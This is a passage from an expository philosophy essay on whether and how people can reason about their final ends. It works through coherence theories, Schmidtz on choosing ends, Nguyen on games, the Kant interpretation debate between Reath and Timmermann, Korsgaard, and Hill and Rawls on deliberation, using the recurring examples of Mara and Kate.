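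A coherent set of ends can also be worthless. The man who spends his evenings copying telephone directories might have only two other ends, silence and an empty flat, and both help him to copy. He satisfies every constraint, whereas Mara satisfies constraints worth 8 out of a possible 10. If coherence were all that mattered, she could improve her position by caring about fewer things. Thagard concedes that people who decide only on the basis of "sex, drugs, and rock and roll" may achieve local coherence, but says they have much to learn about what enriches a life. He is criticizing them for something other than incoherence among their existing goals. The encyclopedia entry *Instrumental Rationality* likewise separates whether someone has reason to hold an attitude from whether the attitude coheres with her others.

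There is another reason coherence at a single time may not be enough. *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001), a dissertation otherwise sympathetic to the approach, warns that small changes in circumstances can radically change which set of ends is most coherent. If Mara takes up duets and her daughter leaves home a year later, the piano no longer supports family time, and the totals become 7 for the book and 6 for the piano. It would be odd to infer from this alone that she should sell the piano. The dissertation concludes that a coherence theory needs some element of stability over time.

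Richardson replies to the Humean that a person is not only balancing desires. She also has many norms, each with some warrant, or justification, and by connecting them she combines their warrant in support of a whole. He also denies that the firmest norms must be the most general. In passages that Garver quotes, he argues that some of the judgements people hold most firmly are quite concrete. This is his answer to Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian moral philosopher who expected practical reasoning to start from a few highly general principles.

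This gives Mara a way to criticise some of her own desires. She may be more certain that it would be mean to write a book to humiliate an old rival than she is of any theory of the good life. Writing the book for that purpose fits badly with her judgement, however strong her spite. Richardson can similarly say that many worthless sets of ends look coherent only because they leave out what the person herself thinks when she considers how she spends her time. He also doesn't have to accept W as a measure of how good a set of ends is. W puts every consideration on one scale, and he argues against Sidgwick that rational choice does not require a common measure of value.

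The reply is convincing for someone like Mara, who already makes judgements of this sort. But a Humean will again treat her judgement about spite as a steady desire not to be mean. To resist this, Richardson needs some judgements to be warranted before anyone fits them together. His dissertation also develops a Kantian version of the theory that includes obligatory ends, which would rule out some coherent sets of ends. They would not help Mara choose, since both her projects are compatible with her duties.

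Richardson shows how people can deliberate about final ends without saying which ends they should have. Yet Garver finds Richardson's conclusions remarkably close to Aristotle's, which are not neutral about how to live. If Richardson is relying on a view about which activities are worthwhile, that view may account for some of the conclusions he attributes to coherence.

Richardson also rejects Cammack's demand that deliberation end with something the agent did not choose. He thinks practical argument does not have to end at any particular place, and that "it is the sovereign deliberator who declares closure", not an ultimate principle. Mara can reasonably stop once her ends support one another and she knows of no firm judgement that counts against them. But the man with the telephone directories can also declare closure, and if he makes no judgements about what is worth doing with an evening,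 Richardson's method gives him no reason to reconsider.

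## Can a final end be chosen for the sake of something else?

Wiggins and Richardson think that people reason about a final end by working out what it should consist of. Schmidtz doubts that this counts as deliberating about the end itself. He points out that a man who is wondering if a maroon tie would go with his suit need not be wondering if he should wear the suit at all. Schmidtz wants to show that people can also reason about whether to have a given final end, using only the reasoning about means that Humeans already accept.

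Schmidtz argues that a person can choose a final end for the sake of something else, because her reasons for choosing an end are separate from her reasons for pursuing it afterwards. Without this distinction, such a choice looks impossible, since an end that she has as a means to something else seems to be instrumental.

### Kate's career

As a teenager, Kate doesn't know what to do with her life, but she wants to settle on a career and so acquire the goals that come with one. She decides that surgery would give her the career she wants, and she goes to medical school. She then pursues surgery as an end in itself.

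Kate's teenage wish to settle on a career is a maieutic end, which she achieves by coming to have another end, surgery. Schmidtz takes the word from the Greek for midwifery. It has long been used for Socrates' way of teaching, because he helped students give birth to knowledge they already had. Kate chose surgery in order to have a career, but it doesn't follow that she operates on people in order to have a career.

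Schmidtz also uses himself as an example. He writes partly because he loves to write. He may have begun to cultivate that love knowing that it would help him get a job at a research university. But he finds it implausible that he therefore could not want to write after he retires. He argues that whether people keep pursuing an end for their original reasons is a question about human psychology, which definitions cannot settle. A person may even choose an end because she expects her reasons to change. A student undecided between several subjects, for example, might pick philosophy partly because she expects to come to see it as good in itself.

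If Kate had become a surgeon only for the prestige, she would lose her reason for operating once she stopped caring about prestige. Her wish to settle on a career also disappears, but because she has achieved it. Achieving an end usually makes the means useless, as a train ticket is of no further use to a traveller who has reached Lisbon. But when Kate achieves her maieutic end of settling on a career, she has only just acquired surgery as something to pursue. She can still value having a career without having to pursue one, just as Schmidtz values his car all the time but only needs to pursue it if the parking brake fails on a hill. The wish to settle on a career returns only if she gives up surgery and wants something new.

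However, the wish for a career is part of a broader wish to find things to live for, and perhaps Kate operates for the sake of that broader wish, which can persist. Schmidtz replies with the case of her marriage. Kate once wanted someone to love, and she came to love her husband. If she were devoted to him only as a means of having someone to live for, his death should leave her where she began, ready to choose somebody else. But her devotion continues after it has stopped serving that purpose, and for a long time nobody else could take his place.

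The example shows that people do come to pursue for its own sake something they first wanted for another reason. It is less clear how often this happens with projects. If Mara took up the piano, could no longer use it after a year, and happily switched to the book, one might suspect that she had only wanted something to do in the evenings.

### What the choice starts from

Kate cannot choose a career without already caring about something. Schmidtz thinks most people just find themselves wanting to survive and wanting to be good at what they do. They need no reason to have these unchosen ends, but they would need a reason to reject them. This makes the ends stable enough to serve as a standard for judging new ones. Kate likes playing jazz guitar, but all her friends say her playing is intolerable. The guitar will never satisfy her wish to be competent, whereas surgery draws on talents she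 has.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thinks a starting point of this kind is indispensable. In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, first published in 1992, Frankfurt (2009) argues that a person can consider what their final ends should be only if their will is already fixed in some respects. He goes further in his later book, *The Reasons of Love*. According to Moran (2007), in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, Frankfurt thinks the question of how one should live is circular, because to know what would count as a good answer, a person must already know what makes one life preferable to another. Frankfurt concludes that they have to begin with the factual question of what they do care about.

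Moran agrees that she has to begin there but denies that this makes the question of how to live defective. Someone investigating the natural world also starts with beliefs and standards she hasn't yet examined, and this doesn't beg the question as long as she can revise them along the way. Schmidtz takes a similar view of unchosen ends, comparing them to a launching pad, which a rocket needs to take off and then leaves behind.

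If a person can leave her starting points behind, she might eventually have a reason for every end she has. Schmidtz uses three models to show how. The models involve the following steps in Kate's case.

1. Kate studies anatomy in order to become a surgeon.
2. She chose to become a surgeon in order to settle on a career.
3. Settling on a career was one way of finding things to live for.
4. Having things to live for strengthens her will to survive and so improves her chances of surviving.
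5. Surviving allows her to go on pursuing the ends she has chosen, including surgery.

An instrumentalist stops at the first step and takes surgery as given. Schmidtz's first model stops at the third, so Kate has a reason for choosing surgery but simply wants to find things to live for. The second model adds the fourth step and takes survival as given, since biology supplies the wish to survive. The third model adds the fifth step, which makes the chain a circle. Survival now serves the ends that Kate adopted partly because they help her survive, and none of her ends is taken as given.

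Schmidtz could have stopped at survival, but he thinks that the will to survive varies in strength over a life and depends partly on a person's own choices. He illustrates this with Ulysses and the Sirens. If Ulysses expected their song to destroy his desire for broccoli, he would shrug and plan to eat something else. Since he expects it to destroy his desire to survive, he ties himself to the mast. In the same way, someone who wants to survive has a reason to protect that desire, and she protects it by finding something to survive for. Schmidtz allows that a desire for happiness or a desire to escape boredom could start the process instead. (Frankfurt thinks that no rational agent can fail to care about being free of boredom, as Muñoz Tobar, in *Sobre el aburrimiento en Humberto Giannini, Harry Frankfurt y Byung-Chul Han*, explains.)

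According to Schmidtz, once every link in the chain is justified, the chain as a whole needs no further justification. But the second step is about choosing surgery, and the fifth is about pursuing it. Suppose Kate asks herself at fifty what makes surgery worth surviving for. Her wish to settle on a career explains why it was rational to choose surgery at eighteen, but she fulfilled that wish long ago. She could answer that surgery gives her something to live for, which again treats it as a means. Or she could answer that she cares about it for its own sake, and Hume would say that she can then give no further reason.

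Schmidtz accepts part of this. He claims to show only that final ends can be rational "as choices, not as ends *per se*". So when he says his third model leaves no loose ends, he means that it leaves no choice without a rationale. That is still more than instrumentalists usually allow. But almost any set of ends could support one another in a circle. The man who devotes ten years to ruining a former friend may keep himself alive for the sake of his revenge, and his revenge may be what makes him want to stay alive.

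### A reason to have ends and a reason to have this one

The title of Frankfurt's essay sounds odd because people usually think of means as useful and of final ends as valuable in themselves. He argues that having final ends is also useful, because without them people would have nothing to work towards and their activity would have no meaning for them. Moran quotes Frankfurt's later description of people who care about nothing, whose desires come and go while they play no part in deciding which ones last.

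Moran questions how much order a good life needs beyond this. A person might enjoy both Schubert and the blues singer John Lee Hooker, or take pride in her job while dreaming of a different life. Moran sees the value of keeping her desires from defeating one another, but he doesn't think it's obvious that she would gain by unifying them further.

The benefit that Frankfurt describes comes from having and pursuing an end, so it can differ from the value of what the person achieves. In a note that Schmidtz quotes, Frankfurt imagines someone who could do a great deal of good merely by pressing a button. He thinks that a life devoted to pressing it would be less meaningful than one devoted to a less valuable end that required complex and varied activity. If a machine could write Mara's book overnight, she would have the book but would still need something to do with her evenings. That need gives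 her a reason to adopt some demanding project, but no reason to prefer the book to the piano, since both are demanding.

Schmidtz faces the same difficulty, because any career would satisfy Kate's wish to settle on a career. He answers that careers can give her more or less to live for, so she can compare them on that basis. An end gives a person something to live for to the extent that pursuing it makes her feel she is doing something important. He offers no way to measure this, and compares his advice to a stockbroker's rule to buy low and sell high, which describes success without specifying which shares to buy.

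The most important goal is not always the best one by this standard. Coaching a children's football team might give someone more to live for than trying to end world hunger, if she finds world hunger overwhelming. A goal can also be too easy. People who build model ships enjoy the intricate work, and they would lose interest if each ship took only a moment. Schmidtz also thinks that people feel important when others depend on them, and he objects that Bob, who regards being high on drugs as good in itself, would become unreliable. The habit would also leave Bob less able to pursue other goals and less inclined to care about them.

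A person can also be satisfied with a choice and still have chosen badly. Schmidtz describes a chess grandmaster who finds chess supremely important, partly because he is losing the capacity to find anything else important. He is completely satisfied with his choice, but if a different one would have left him capable of greater satisfaction, he may have less to live for than he could have had. Schmidtz warns against judging such people too quickly, and mentions the mathematician Paul Erdős, who had no home, job or hobbies but published around fifteen hundred papers.

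These comparisons make it possible for people to be wrong about their ends, as any theory of rational choice should. David Sobel makes this point in his symposium paper *Instrumental Rationality*. He argues that if adopting an end automatically gave a person a reason to achieve it, nobody could adopt an end that she had no reason to adopt. Schmidtz avoids this result because Kate can choose a career that gives her little to live for.

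Mara can also use Schmidtz's criteria. She might ask whether she has enough talent for the piano to find it satisfying, or whether anyone would be waiting to read her book. If neither project seems better, he advises her to pick one, as he does the runner with the stationary bicycle, and adds that she can hope to grow into it. Once the drawbacks of hesitating become too great, Mara has a decisive reason to stop hesitating, but still no decisive reason to write the book.

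These criteria all concern what a project does for the person who pursues it. The man who copies out telephone directories has something to live for if he feels that copying them is important, and Schmidtz would count this as a fact about him. One could warn him that his interests may be narrowing like the grandmaster's, but they might not be. The man bent on revenge may meet the criteria even better, since his project is difficult, suits his talents and has held his attention for ten years. One can condemn him morally, but he passes most of Schmidtz's tests. An intuitionist would say that the tests leave out whether a project is worth anything.

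A Humean can accept nearly everything in Schmidtz's argument, because the agent in it starts with a desire and finds means to satisfy it. Schmidtz has a good reply to Bertrand Russell, but he does not refute Hume's claim that reason needs a passion to start from.

### Wanting something because it is useful to want it

Schmidtz's argument also assumes that a person can come to have a final end because having it would be useful. Games may be the clearest evidence of this. In *Games and the Art of Agency*, Nguyen (2019) starts from Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Some players want to win, or want the money or honour that winning brings. Nguyen is more interested in those he calls striving players, who take on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle.

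Nguyen once took up racquetball with his wife for their health and enjoyment. He imagines a professional offering free lessons to him alone, and thinks he could sensibly refuse, because the lessons would spoil the games by making them one-sided. A person who only wanted to win as often as possible would accept. Yet during a game Nguyen has to try hard to win, or neither of them will enjoy it. He calls winning a disposable end, one that a player takes up temporarily. Before a board game, for example, nobody cares about the green tokens in the box. An hour later the players are worrying about who has more of them, and when the game is over they stop caring and put the tokens away.

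The player has to treat winning much like a final end while the game lasts. Nguyen tells of a ten-year-old who so enjoyed beating his father at Monopoly that, whenever his father was about to lose, the boy gave him money in order to bankrupt him again. This would make sense for someone who saw winning only as a way to prolong the struggle, but it makes a serious contest impossible. Most players avoid the problem by putting their larger purpose out of mind. Nguyen describes this as a temporary agency inside the player's overall agency. She is absorbed in winning but occasionally checks whether she is having fun, and she stops if the fire alarm goes off.

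Riggle (2021), in *Comments on Thi Nguyen's Games*, describes this as temporarily caring about an end "as final". Nguyen concludes that winning really is the player's end for as long as she plays, and that she isn't only pretending to care about it, because she decides what to do based on what will help her win. A confidence trickster who pretends to love a millionaire decides based on what will get him the money.

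A more serious objection comes from Elijah Millgram, who worked with Thagard on the coherence theory. Millgram imagines a car salesman who would sell more cars if he wanted moonroofs and similar extras for himself, so he takes a pill that makes him want them. When he later loses his job, his employer offers him a discount on a car with all the extras. Millgram thinks the salesman would not pay for a moonroof, because he would remember that he took the pill to sell cars and never had any reason to think moonroofs worth having. Since the apparent desire gives him no reason to act on it, Millgram denies that it was ever a real desire.

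Nguyen accepts this verdict on the salesman but not on the player. He distinguishes three kinds of reason for wanting something:

- The thing may be worth having. A moonroof might let in more light.
- It may be useful just to have the desire, as it is for the salesman, who needs only the enthusiasm.
- It may be useful to act on the desire. The racquetball player gets his exercise only if wanting to win makes him run after the ball.

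The salesman's reason for having the desire gives him no reason to buy a moonroof, but the player's reason for wanting to win is also a reason to try to win. By this test, Kate resembles the player. Enthusiasm about surgery would not by itself give her a career, so her reason for wanting to be a surgeon is also a reason to train and practise as one. The same is true of Mara, who cannot fill her evenings just by wishing she could play the piano.

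Games still differ from careers and marriages. As Camp reports, Nguyen thinks a person can drop a disposable end without much damage to her lasting values or her sense of who she is. Kate cannot drop her devotion to her husband that way. Nguyen himself says a temporary agency would not help someone who wanted love for the sake of her own pleasure. She could put that motive out of mind for a while, but it would remain her justification for loving, so what she had would not be love. Schmidtz's account fits Kate's marriage better. Her wish to find someone to love led her to her husband, but once she loves him she no longer needs that wish as a reason.

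It takes time for Kate's reasons to change in this way. Schmidtz says that people usually grow into a career or a marriage gradually, by habit. Millgram also thinks that people's final ends change slowly, as they try out a way of life and find out whether it suits them. Nguyen uses games to show that the change can be quick, since a player can commit fully to a game within minutes, but gradual change is a believable description of Kate's years at medical school.

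Schmidtz does not need to decide what happens to Kate during those years, but the wider dispute depends on it. If she merely gets used to surgery until she wants to do it, a Humean can explain her new end as a new desire. If she discovers in the operating theatre that surgery is worth doing, an intuitionist will say she has recognised a value that was there before she enrolled. On either account, her earlier need for a career is not why she operates now.

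## Did Kant hold that reason sets non-moral ends?

Kantians can describe Kate's years at medical school in a third way. They would say that at some point she makes surgery her end, and that she exercises her reason in doing so, whatever she has come to want or discovered along the way. Kantians usually credit this idea to Immanuel Kant, but scholars disagree about whether he held it. They agree that he thought reason sets the ends that morality requires. If he thought reason had no part in setting ends like surgery or the piano, he was closer to Hume on this subject than most of his followers are.

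### Humanity and culture

Much of the evidence comes from *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, part of Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). Kant argues there that every action has an end, and that nobody can have an end without making it her own. He concludes that having an end is "an act of the freedom of the agent" and not an effect of nature. He says this about ends in general, before turning to ends that are duties.

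Later in the same text, he writes that the power to set oneself an end distinguishes humanity from the animals. By "humanity" he means something in each person, not the human race. He infers that people have a duty to develop their abilities so that they can pursue all sorts of ends, though they don't yet know which they will adopt.

In a passage that Reath quotes, Korsgaard takes humanity to be the capacity to decide, under the influence of reason, that something is worth pursuing for its own sake, whether or not it aids survival or satisfies an instinct. Hill and Allen Wood, another Kantian, think the word covers all of a person's rational abilities, and Wood stresses the ability to set ends. On any of these readings, Mara exercises her humanity both when she does her duty and when she takes up the piano.

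In the other main text, the *Critique of the Power of Judgement* (1790), Kant discusses culture, the development of a person's aptitude for ends of any kind. He divides culture into skill, the ability to achieve one's ends, and discipline, which concerns the choice of ends. Discipline frees the will from "the despotism of desires", under which people cannot choose for themselves. Reath adds that discipline makes people receptive to ends that inclination would not give them. Kant seems to include the fine arts and the sciences among these ends.

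This is probably the best evidence that Kant thought reason does more than find means, since finding means requires only skill. Suppose Mara watches television every evening because she feels like it. Discipline would let her seriously consider writing a book, which she may never do even if she has all the skill she needs to write one.

But Kant calls discipline "negative", and he states no positive principle for evaluating ends. Discipline removes an obstacle to choosing well without showing Mara what a good choice would be. Reath thinks this fits his procedural account, but it also fits a weaker view. Hume could agree that Mara should not let her mood at seven o'clock govern her life, because her calmer desires ought to have a chance to prevail.

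### Timmermann's reading

The Kant scholar Jens Timmermann rejects the broad interpretation of humanity. According to Reath, who argues against him, Timmermann takes Kant to believe that inclination determines our non-moral ends and that reason only helps us pursue them. We set these ends freely only in the sense that we can reject, on moral grounds, any end that comes from inclination. Humanity is then the capacity to set ends that morality requires. On this reading, Mara's end of playing the piano comes from inclination, and she uses reason to find a teacher. She is free in that she can give up the piano if it would be wrong to continue.

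Kant gives the example of a man who is resolved on some enjoyment, however much he loses by it, but who gives it up without hesitation, though very reluctantly, when he finds that it would make him neglect an official duty or a sick father. Kant thinks that this man proves his freedom in the highest degree. Kant doesn't suggest that the man should have asked whether the enjoyment was worth what he lost by it. Elsewhere in the text, Kant distinguishes the ends that people adopt in accordance with their "sensible impulses" from the ends they ought to have.

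In the next sentence, however, he says that the study of these non-moral ends includes "the rules of prudence in the choice of its ends". So he thinks there are rules for choosing such ends as well as for pursuing them. Timmermann could reply that everyone already wants to be happy, and that prudence merely selects whatever will bring it about. But a person who gives up the piano because it is making her miserable has rejected, for non-moral reasons, an end that came from inclination. Reason has then done more than Timmermann's reading allows, even if its standard came from her natural wish for happiness.

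The two sides also disagree about how to translate Kant's sentence on humanity. The German phrase is *das Vermögen, sich überhaupt irgend einen Zweck zu setzen*. Mary Gregor, whose English version most scholars use, translates this as "the capacity to set oneself an end - any end whatsoever". Timmermann finds this misleading and prefers "the capacity at all to set oneself an end". The translations differ over *überhaupt*, which can mean "at all" or "in general". Gregor's version suggests that Kant was impressed by the variety of things people can choose. If Timmermann's is right, Kant may have been impressed that people can set ends in the first place, which could be true even if they set ends only when they adopt moral ones.

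In *Kant's Menschheit and Its Interpretations* (*Menschheit* means "humanity"), Chaly also suspects that Gregor overemphasises the arbitrariness of the choice. Thomas Abbott's older translation leaves out *überhaupt*, so the question doesn't arise. Reath replies that he cannot see how the sentence by itself supports the narrow reading, even in Timmermann's wording. He seems right, since people who can set ends at all might be able to set non-moral ones. Kant's next remark, about being able to realise all sorts of possible ends, doesn't decide the matter either, because he could be talking only about skill.

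Korsgaard also supports the broad reading with a line from Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), which says that rational nature differs from the rest of nature in that it sets itself an end (quoted in German and English in Englert's *Kant Starter Package*). Kant probably has a moral end in mind, because his next sentence calls this end the matter of every good will, though out of context the line looks like a plain statement of Korsgaard's view.

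Two passages that Chaly discusses are more helpful. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant writes that a human being, considered as part of nature, is of slight importance. His understanding and his ability to set himself ends give him only the value of something useful. He has dignity because his reason is also capable of morality. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant lists humanity separately from personality, the capacity to respect the moral law. Humanity there includes the tendency to judge one's own happiness by comparison with other people's, which Kant says requires reason. Mara's wish for the standing of an author might be an example of this tendency.

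Both passages count against Timmermann's view, because in each Kant describes something people do with their understanding or reason before morality comes in. They also pose a problem for Korsgaard's view. If the ability to set ends only makes a person useful, it can hardly be the reason others must treat her as an end in herself. In *Glasgow's Conception of Kantian Humanity*, Dean argues that only a good will, the will of someone committed to morality, has that status. One can accept Dean's view of what deserves respect and still think that, for Kant, people use reason when they choose a career. Chaly similarly concludes that the capacity to set ends is essential to humanity but not the whole of it.

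### Acting on an inclination

In the *Religion*, Kant makes a further claim that might seem to settle the dispute. He says that an incentive can lead a free person to act only if she has taken it up into her maxim, the principle on which she acts. Scholars call this the incorporation thesis, following Henry Allison. On this view, Mara's longing for music leads her to the piano only if she adopts a principle, perhaps that she will spend her evenings on music because she enjoys it.

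In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard (2021) writes that an antelope that sees a lion knows to run but does not know that she has a reason to run. Human beings, unlike other animals, can ask whether the grounds on which they are about to act are adequate reasons, and act accordingly.

The incorporation thesis implies that an inclination never produces an action by itself, but it does not settle whether reason sets every end or which standards an agent should apply when she takes up an inclination. Timmermann and Reath can both accept the thesis while disagreeing about those standards. On Timmermann's reading, Mara's wish to play the piano comes from inclination, and she freely adopts the principle of playing it, though the only thing that could count against doing so is that it would be wrong. Reath thinks that she must also judge whether her enjoyment is a good enough reason to give up her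 evenings.

Some philosophers have recently questioned how separate inclination and reason are. Kant defines inclination as habitual desire, and most scholars assume that he follows Plato and Aristotle in dividing the mind into a rational and a non-rational part. Tamar Schapiro, a contemporary Kantian, bases her account of inclination on such a division. In *Feeling Like It* (2021), she compares the non-rational part to an inner animal that is already drawn towards something when the person decides whether to go along with it. Merritt, however, argues in *Kant and Psychological Monism* that Kant's own account of inclination suggests a mind without separate rational and non-rational parts.

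On Schapiro's view, Mara finds herself drawn to the piano and then has to decide what to do about it. This fits the picture of inclination proposing ends from outside reason. If Merritt is right, Mara's attraction may involve her rational abilities from the start. She might not long to play a particular sonata unless she understood something about its structure. It would then be misleading to say that inclination gives her the end and reason only looks for means. But her understanding could help form the desire without giving her a standard for judging whether to act on it, so Merritt's view would not establish Reath's.

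Reath says that the remarks on culture and humanity, taken together, are fairly conclusive evidence that Kant gave practical reason some role in setting non-moral ends. That seems fair, as long as one stresses "some". Kant thinks that people set their ends freely, that prudence has rules for choosing them, and that discipline makes people better at choosing. He does not explain what would make the piano a better choice than the book for someone who could be happy with either. Reath does not claim that Kant explains this, and he offers his own account as a Kantian one whatever Kant believed.

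### Does choosing an end make it good?

In a 1986 paper, Korsgaard attributed a much bolder idea to Kant, that people confer value on their ends by choosing them rationally. Her argument starts with something a person has chosen and repeatedly asks what makes it good. Kahn illustrates the argument with a piece of chocolate in *Korsgaard's Expanded Regress Argument*.

1. A rational person who decides to eat the chocolate must regard eating it as good.
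2. Eating chocolate is not good in all circumstances, so there must be some condition that makes it good now. Part of the condition is that he wants it.
3. Wanting it is not enough. A man with gout may want red meat, but eating it will make him less happy. So the chocolate must also contribute to the person's happiness.
4. His happiness is good only if he deserves it, and he deserves it only if he has a good will.
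5. A good will is good without any further condition, so the questions stop there.
6. A good will is the capacity for rational choice, successfully exercised. So in regarding the chocolate as good, he treats his capacity for rational choice as unconditionally good.

Korsgaard thinks that because a rational agent values his capacity for rational choice as such, and not because it is his, consistency requires him to value it in everyone. Her larger aim was to explain Kant's principle that people must never treat one another merely as means, but her claim that rational choice makes things good also matters for discretionary ends. As Reath explains, an end that is good in her sense gives every rational being a reason to bring it about. If Mara rationally chose to learn the piano, her neighbours would also have a reason to see that she did. Hill rejects this, although he too thinks that for Kant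 things are valuable because they are objects of rational willing.

Timmermann (2006), in *Value without regress*, denies that Kant ever gave such an argument. In the *Groundwork* passage Korsgaard relies on, Kant is looking for something that could be an end for everyone. He considers the things people are inclined to want, then the inclinations themselves, then beings without reason, and settles on rational beings. Timmermann reads this as a survey of candidates, not a search for the condition of each thing's value. The first step resembles Korsgaard's, because Kant says that the objects of inclination would be worthless if nobody had the inclinations. The next steps do not, since Kant dismisses inclinations on the ground that rational beings would rather be free of them, and beings without reason are not a condition of anything earlier in the list.

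Timmermann also objects that Korsgaard blurs Kant's sharp distinction between moral and non-moral goodness. The problem appears in the fourth step. A dishonest man may not deserve to enjoy his chocolate, but that doesn't make it a poor choice of dessert. The fourth step also wouldn't help Mara choose between the book and the piano, since her character is the same whichever she chooses.

These objections concern what Kant thought, and Korsgaard's argument could be sound even if it isn't his. Donald Regan, as Reath reports, objects that its conclusion makes little sense, because a choice can be rational only if it is guided by a standard that the person did not create by choosing. Suppose that neither the book nor the piano had anything to recommend it until Mara chose one. She would have no reason to choose either. Whichever she chose would then become good, so she could not have chosen badly.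 Korsgaard can reply that only *rational* choices confer value. But then something must make Mara's choice rational, and it cannot be the value that the choice is supposed to produce.

Reath agrees that choosing an end does not make it good, but he thinks Korsgaard's wording contributed to the trouble. Korsgaard also says that the things people choose have "a basic suitableness to us" which comes from nature, so she does not think people choose without any basis.

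Korsgaard's later version of the argument relies more on this suitability. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, she says she no longer needs the general claim that the condition of all value must itself be valuable. She starts instead from the idea that valuing a person normally means treating what that person chooses or cares about as worth something. Someone who treats his own interests as mattering just because they are his shows that he values himself. Korsgaard extends this to other animals, since things can be good or bad for them too. Kahn observes that she earlier held that nothing would be good without rational beings, but later said sentient beings instead.

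This version is easier to defend against Regan, but it gives rational choice a smaller role. If playing the piano is good because it serves Mara's interests, then both it and writing the book were good in that way before she chose between them. The argument may explain why her projects matter at all, but it no longer implies that she makes one of them good by choosing it.

Regan goes further and suggests that rational choice presupposes objective values of the kind intuitionists believe in. This does not follow from his objection. Mara needs a standard that does not depend on *this* choice, though it might still depend on human beings in some other way. Similarly, no speaker can change what "piano" means by deciding to use the word differently, but it would mean nothing if there were no speakers. Reath holds a comparable view of value, on which things are worth choosing in relation to human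 interests and the way people reflect on them, but no single act of choice makes them so.

On this view, Mara can be wrong about whether the piano is worth taking up, and deciding to take it up does not make it more worthwhile. Reath still thinks that her decision gives her a further reason to practise, but this is a reason to pursue an end she has already judged worthwhile, and she cannot appeal to it when she asks whether the piano was worth choosing.

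## What does a procedure for choosing ends require, and does it decide what is worthwhile?

Mara has to judge whether the piano is worth choosing before she chooses it. Reath calls this the "evaluative moment" of setting an end and distinguishes it from the moment of commitment, when she makes the piano her end. On his account, she cannot get a list of worthwhile ends from reason, so his procedural constraints have to guide her judgement at the evaluative moment.

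### Deep deliberation

The most important of these constraints come from Hill's *Pains and projects* (1991). Hill finds that classic theories of practical reason often have implausible implications in particular cases. On some theories, people should act on whatever they currently prefer, which he thinks shows too little concern for their future. On others, they should maximise something over their whole lives, such as desire satisfaction or the balance of pleasure over pain, which he thinks shows too much.

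Hill's alternative, as Reath presents it, is deep deliberation, in which a person examines whether she can justify an end to herself, both now and later. She isn't trying to measure how strongly she wants the end or explain why. Mara's wish to make her old rival feel small might explain why she would write a book, but she needs to know whether it is a good reason to spend two years of evenings writing.

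Morality aside, Mara owes nobody else an account of how she spends those evenings, so she must justify the choice only to herself. She must also consider how the choice would change her, since a project that lasts for years shapes the person who pursues it, and she will have to live as that person. She is reflectively satisfied if she would approve of the choice and its effect on her after careful scrutiny, and would go on approving. This is more than feeling pleased with herself, since she might feel pleased only because she hasn't thought about it. Reath asks whether she has *reason* to be satisfied.

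### From attraction to judgement

Reath describes the process in two stages. In the first, some feature of an activity attracts Mara because of desires and dispositions she already has. Kantians call such a feature an incentive. She experiences it as an apparent reason, not as a mere impulse. When she hears a neighbour practising, for example, the music seems to her to be a reason to learn to play, though she hasn't yet judged that it is one.

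At the second stage, she tests the apparent reasons. Reath's constraints come to roughly the following:

1. State the reasons for and against the end.
2. Examine each of them critically.
3. Check that the resulting judgement is stable over time.
4. Give weight to other people's judgements about the end.
5. Allow for future needs and interests, including the interest in being able to reassess one's ends and adopt new ones.
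6. Ask whether one would be satisfied, now and later, with what the commitment would make of oneself.

The first four constraints resemble ones that T. M. Scanlon, an American moral philosopher, had proposed. Scanlon also raised a question any such account must answer. If Mara changes her mind after reflection, why should she regard the change as a correction and not just a different reaction? Reath answers that the constraints give her a standard by which the later reaction can be better than the earlier one.

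Suppose Mara is thinking of writing a history of her town. She gives three reasons: the subject interests her, somebody should record the older residents' memories, and the book would make her rival feel small. She gives two reasons for playing the piano: the music itself and the duets with her daughter.

She then examines these reasons. The duets depend on whether her daughter wants to play them, so she asks, and her daughter does. She also considers whether the rival would mind about the book. He would, because he has been trying to write a history of the town for years.

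Over the next few weeks, she returns to the question on good days and bad. Her enthusiasm for the piano rises after a concert and then falls again, but she continues to think playing would be worthwhile. Her spite is steady too, since she has disliked the man for fifteen years.

When she consults other people, a friend who reads a lot of local history tells her that most of it is dull. She takes this seriously but decides he would think differently if he had heard the residents talk. Reath allows her to conclude that others are missing something, provided she has given due weight to what they think. Her friends all understand why she would enjoy humiliating the rival, but none thinks it is worth doing.

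Mara's future needs rule out one version of the piano project. A teacher offers to take her on if she leaves her job and practises for six hours a day. If she accepted and later lost interest, she would have little money and few other options, so she looks for a teacher who expects less.

Finally, she imagines being seventy and looking back. If she writes the book, she will have listened to her neighbours and written down what they knew. If she takes up the piano, she will have learned something difficult in middle age and shared it with her daughter. She would be content with either, but not with having spent two years of evenings spiting a man she didn't like. The spite therefore fails as a reason, although it is steady and rests on no false belief.

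This doesn't rule out the book, because Mara has other reasons to write it. She has to decide whether those reasons are enough without the spite, and she might drop a chapter she had planned only to embarrass the rival's family. She might also find a worthwhile end unsatisfying because it doesn't suit her, for example if she turned out to have no ear for music. Reath sets such cases aside to focus on whether the end itself is worthwhile.

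### Rawls on plans and self-reproach

The idea that people should choose with their later judgement in mind also appears in political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) defines a person's good by the plan of life that she would choose with "deliberative rationality". This would require her to reflect carefully, reason without error, know all the relevant facts and imagine accurately what it would be like to carry out each plan. Since nobody knows all the facts, he calls a plan subjectively rational if the person has done the best she can with what she knows. Rawls thinks she should stop deliberating once the likely improvement to her plan is no longer worth the effort.

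Some of Rawls's advice would fit easily into Reath's list. He recommends keeping one's options open until the facts are clear, and he rejects giving an aim less weight merely because it is in the future. He also thinks it helps to know how a desire or aversion arose. If Mara dislikes scales because a harsh teacher once made her practise them, knowing this may weaken her dislike.

The closest parallel is Rawls's principle of responsibility to self. He says a rational person acts so that she never needs to blame herself, however her plans turn out. If Mara finishes her book and no publisher wants it, she may be very disappointed, but she has no reason to blame herself if the risk seemed worth taking given what she knew at the time. Rawls imagines someone who cares little about other people's affairs and no more about how he will later view his present actions. Such a person, Rawls says, does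 not see himself as one enduring individual.

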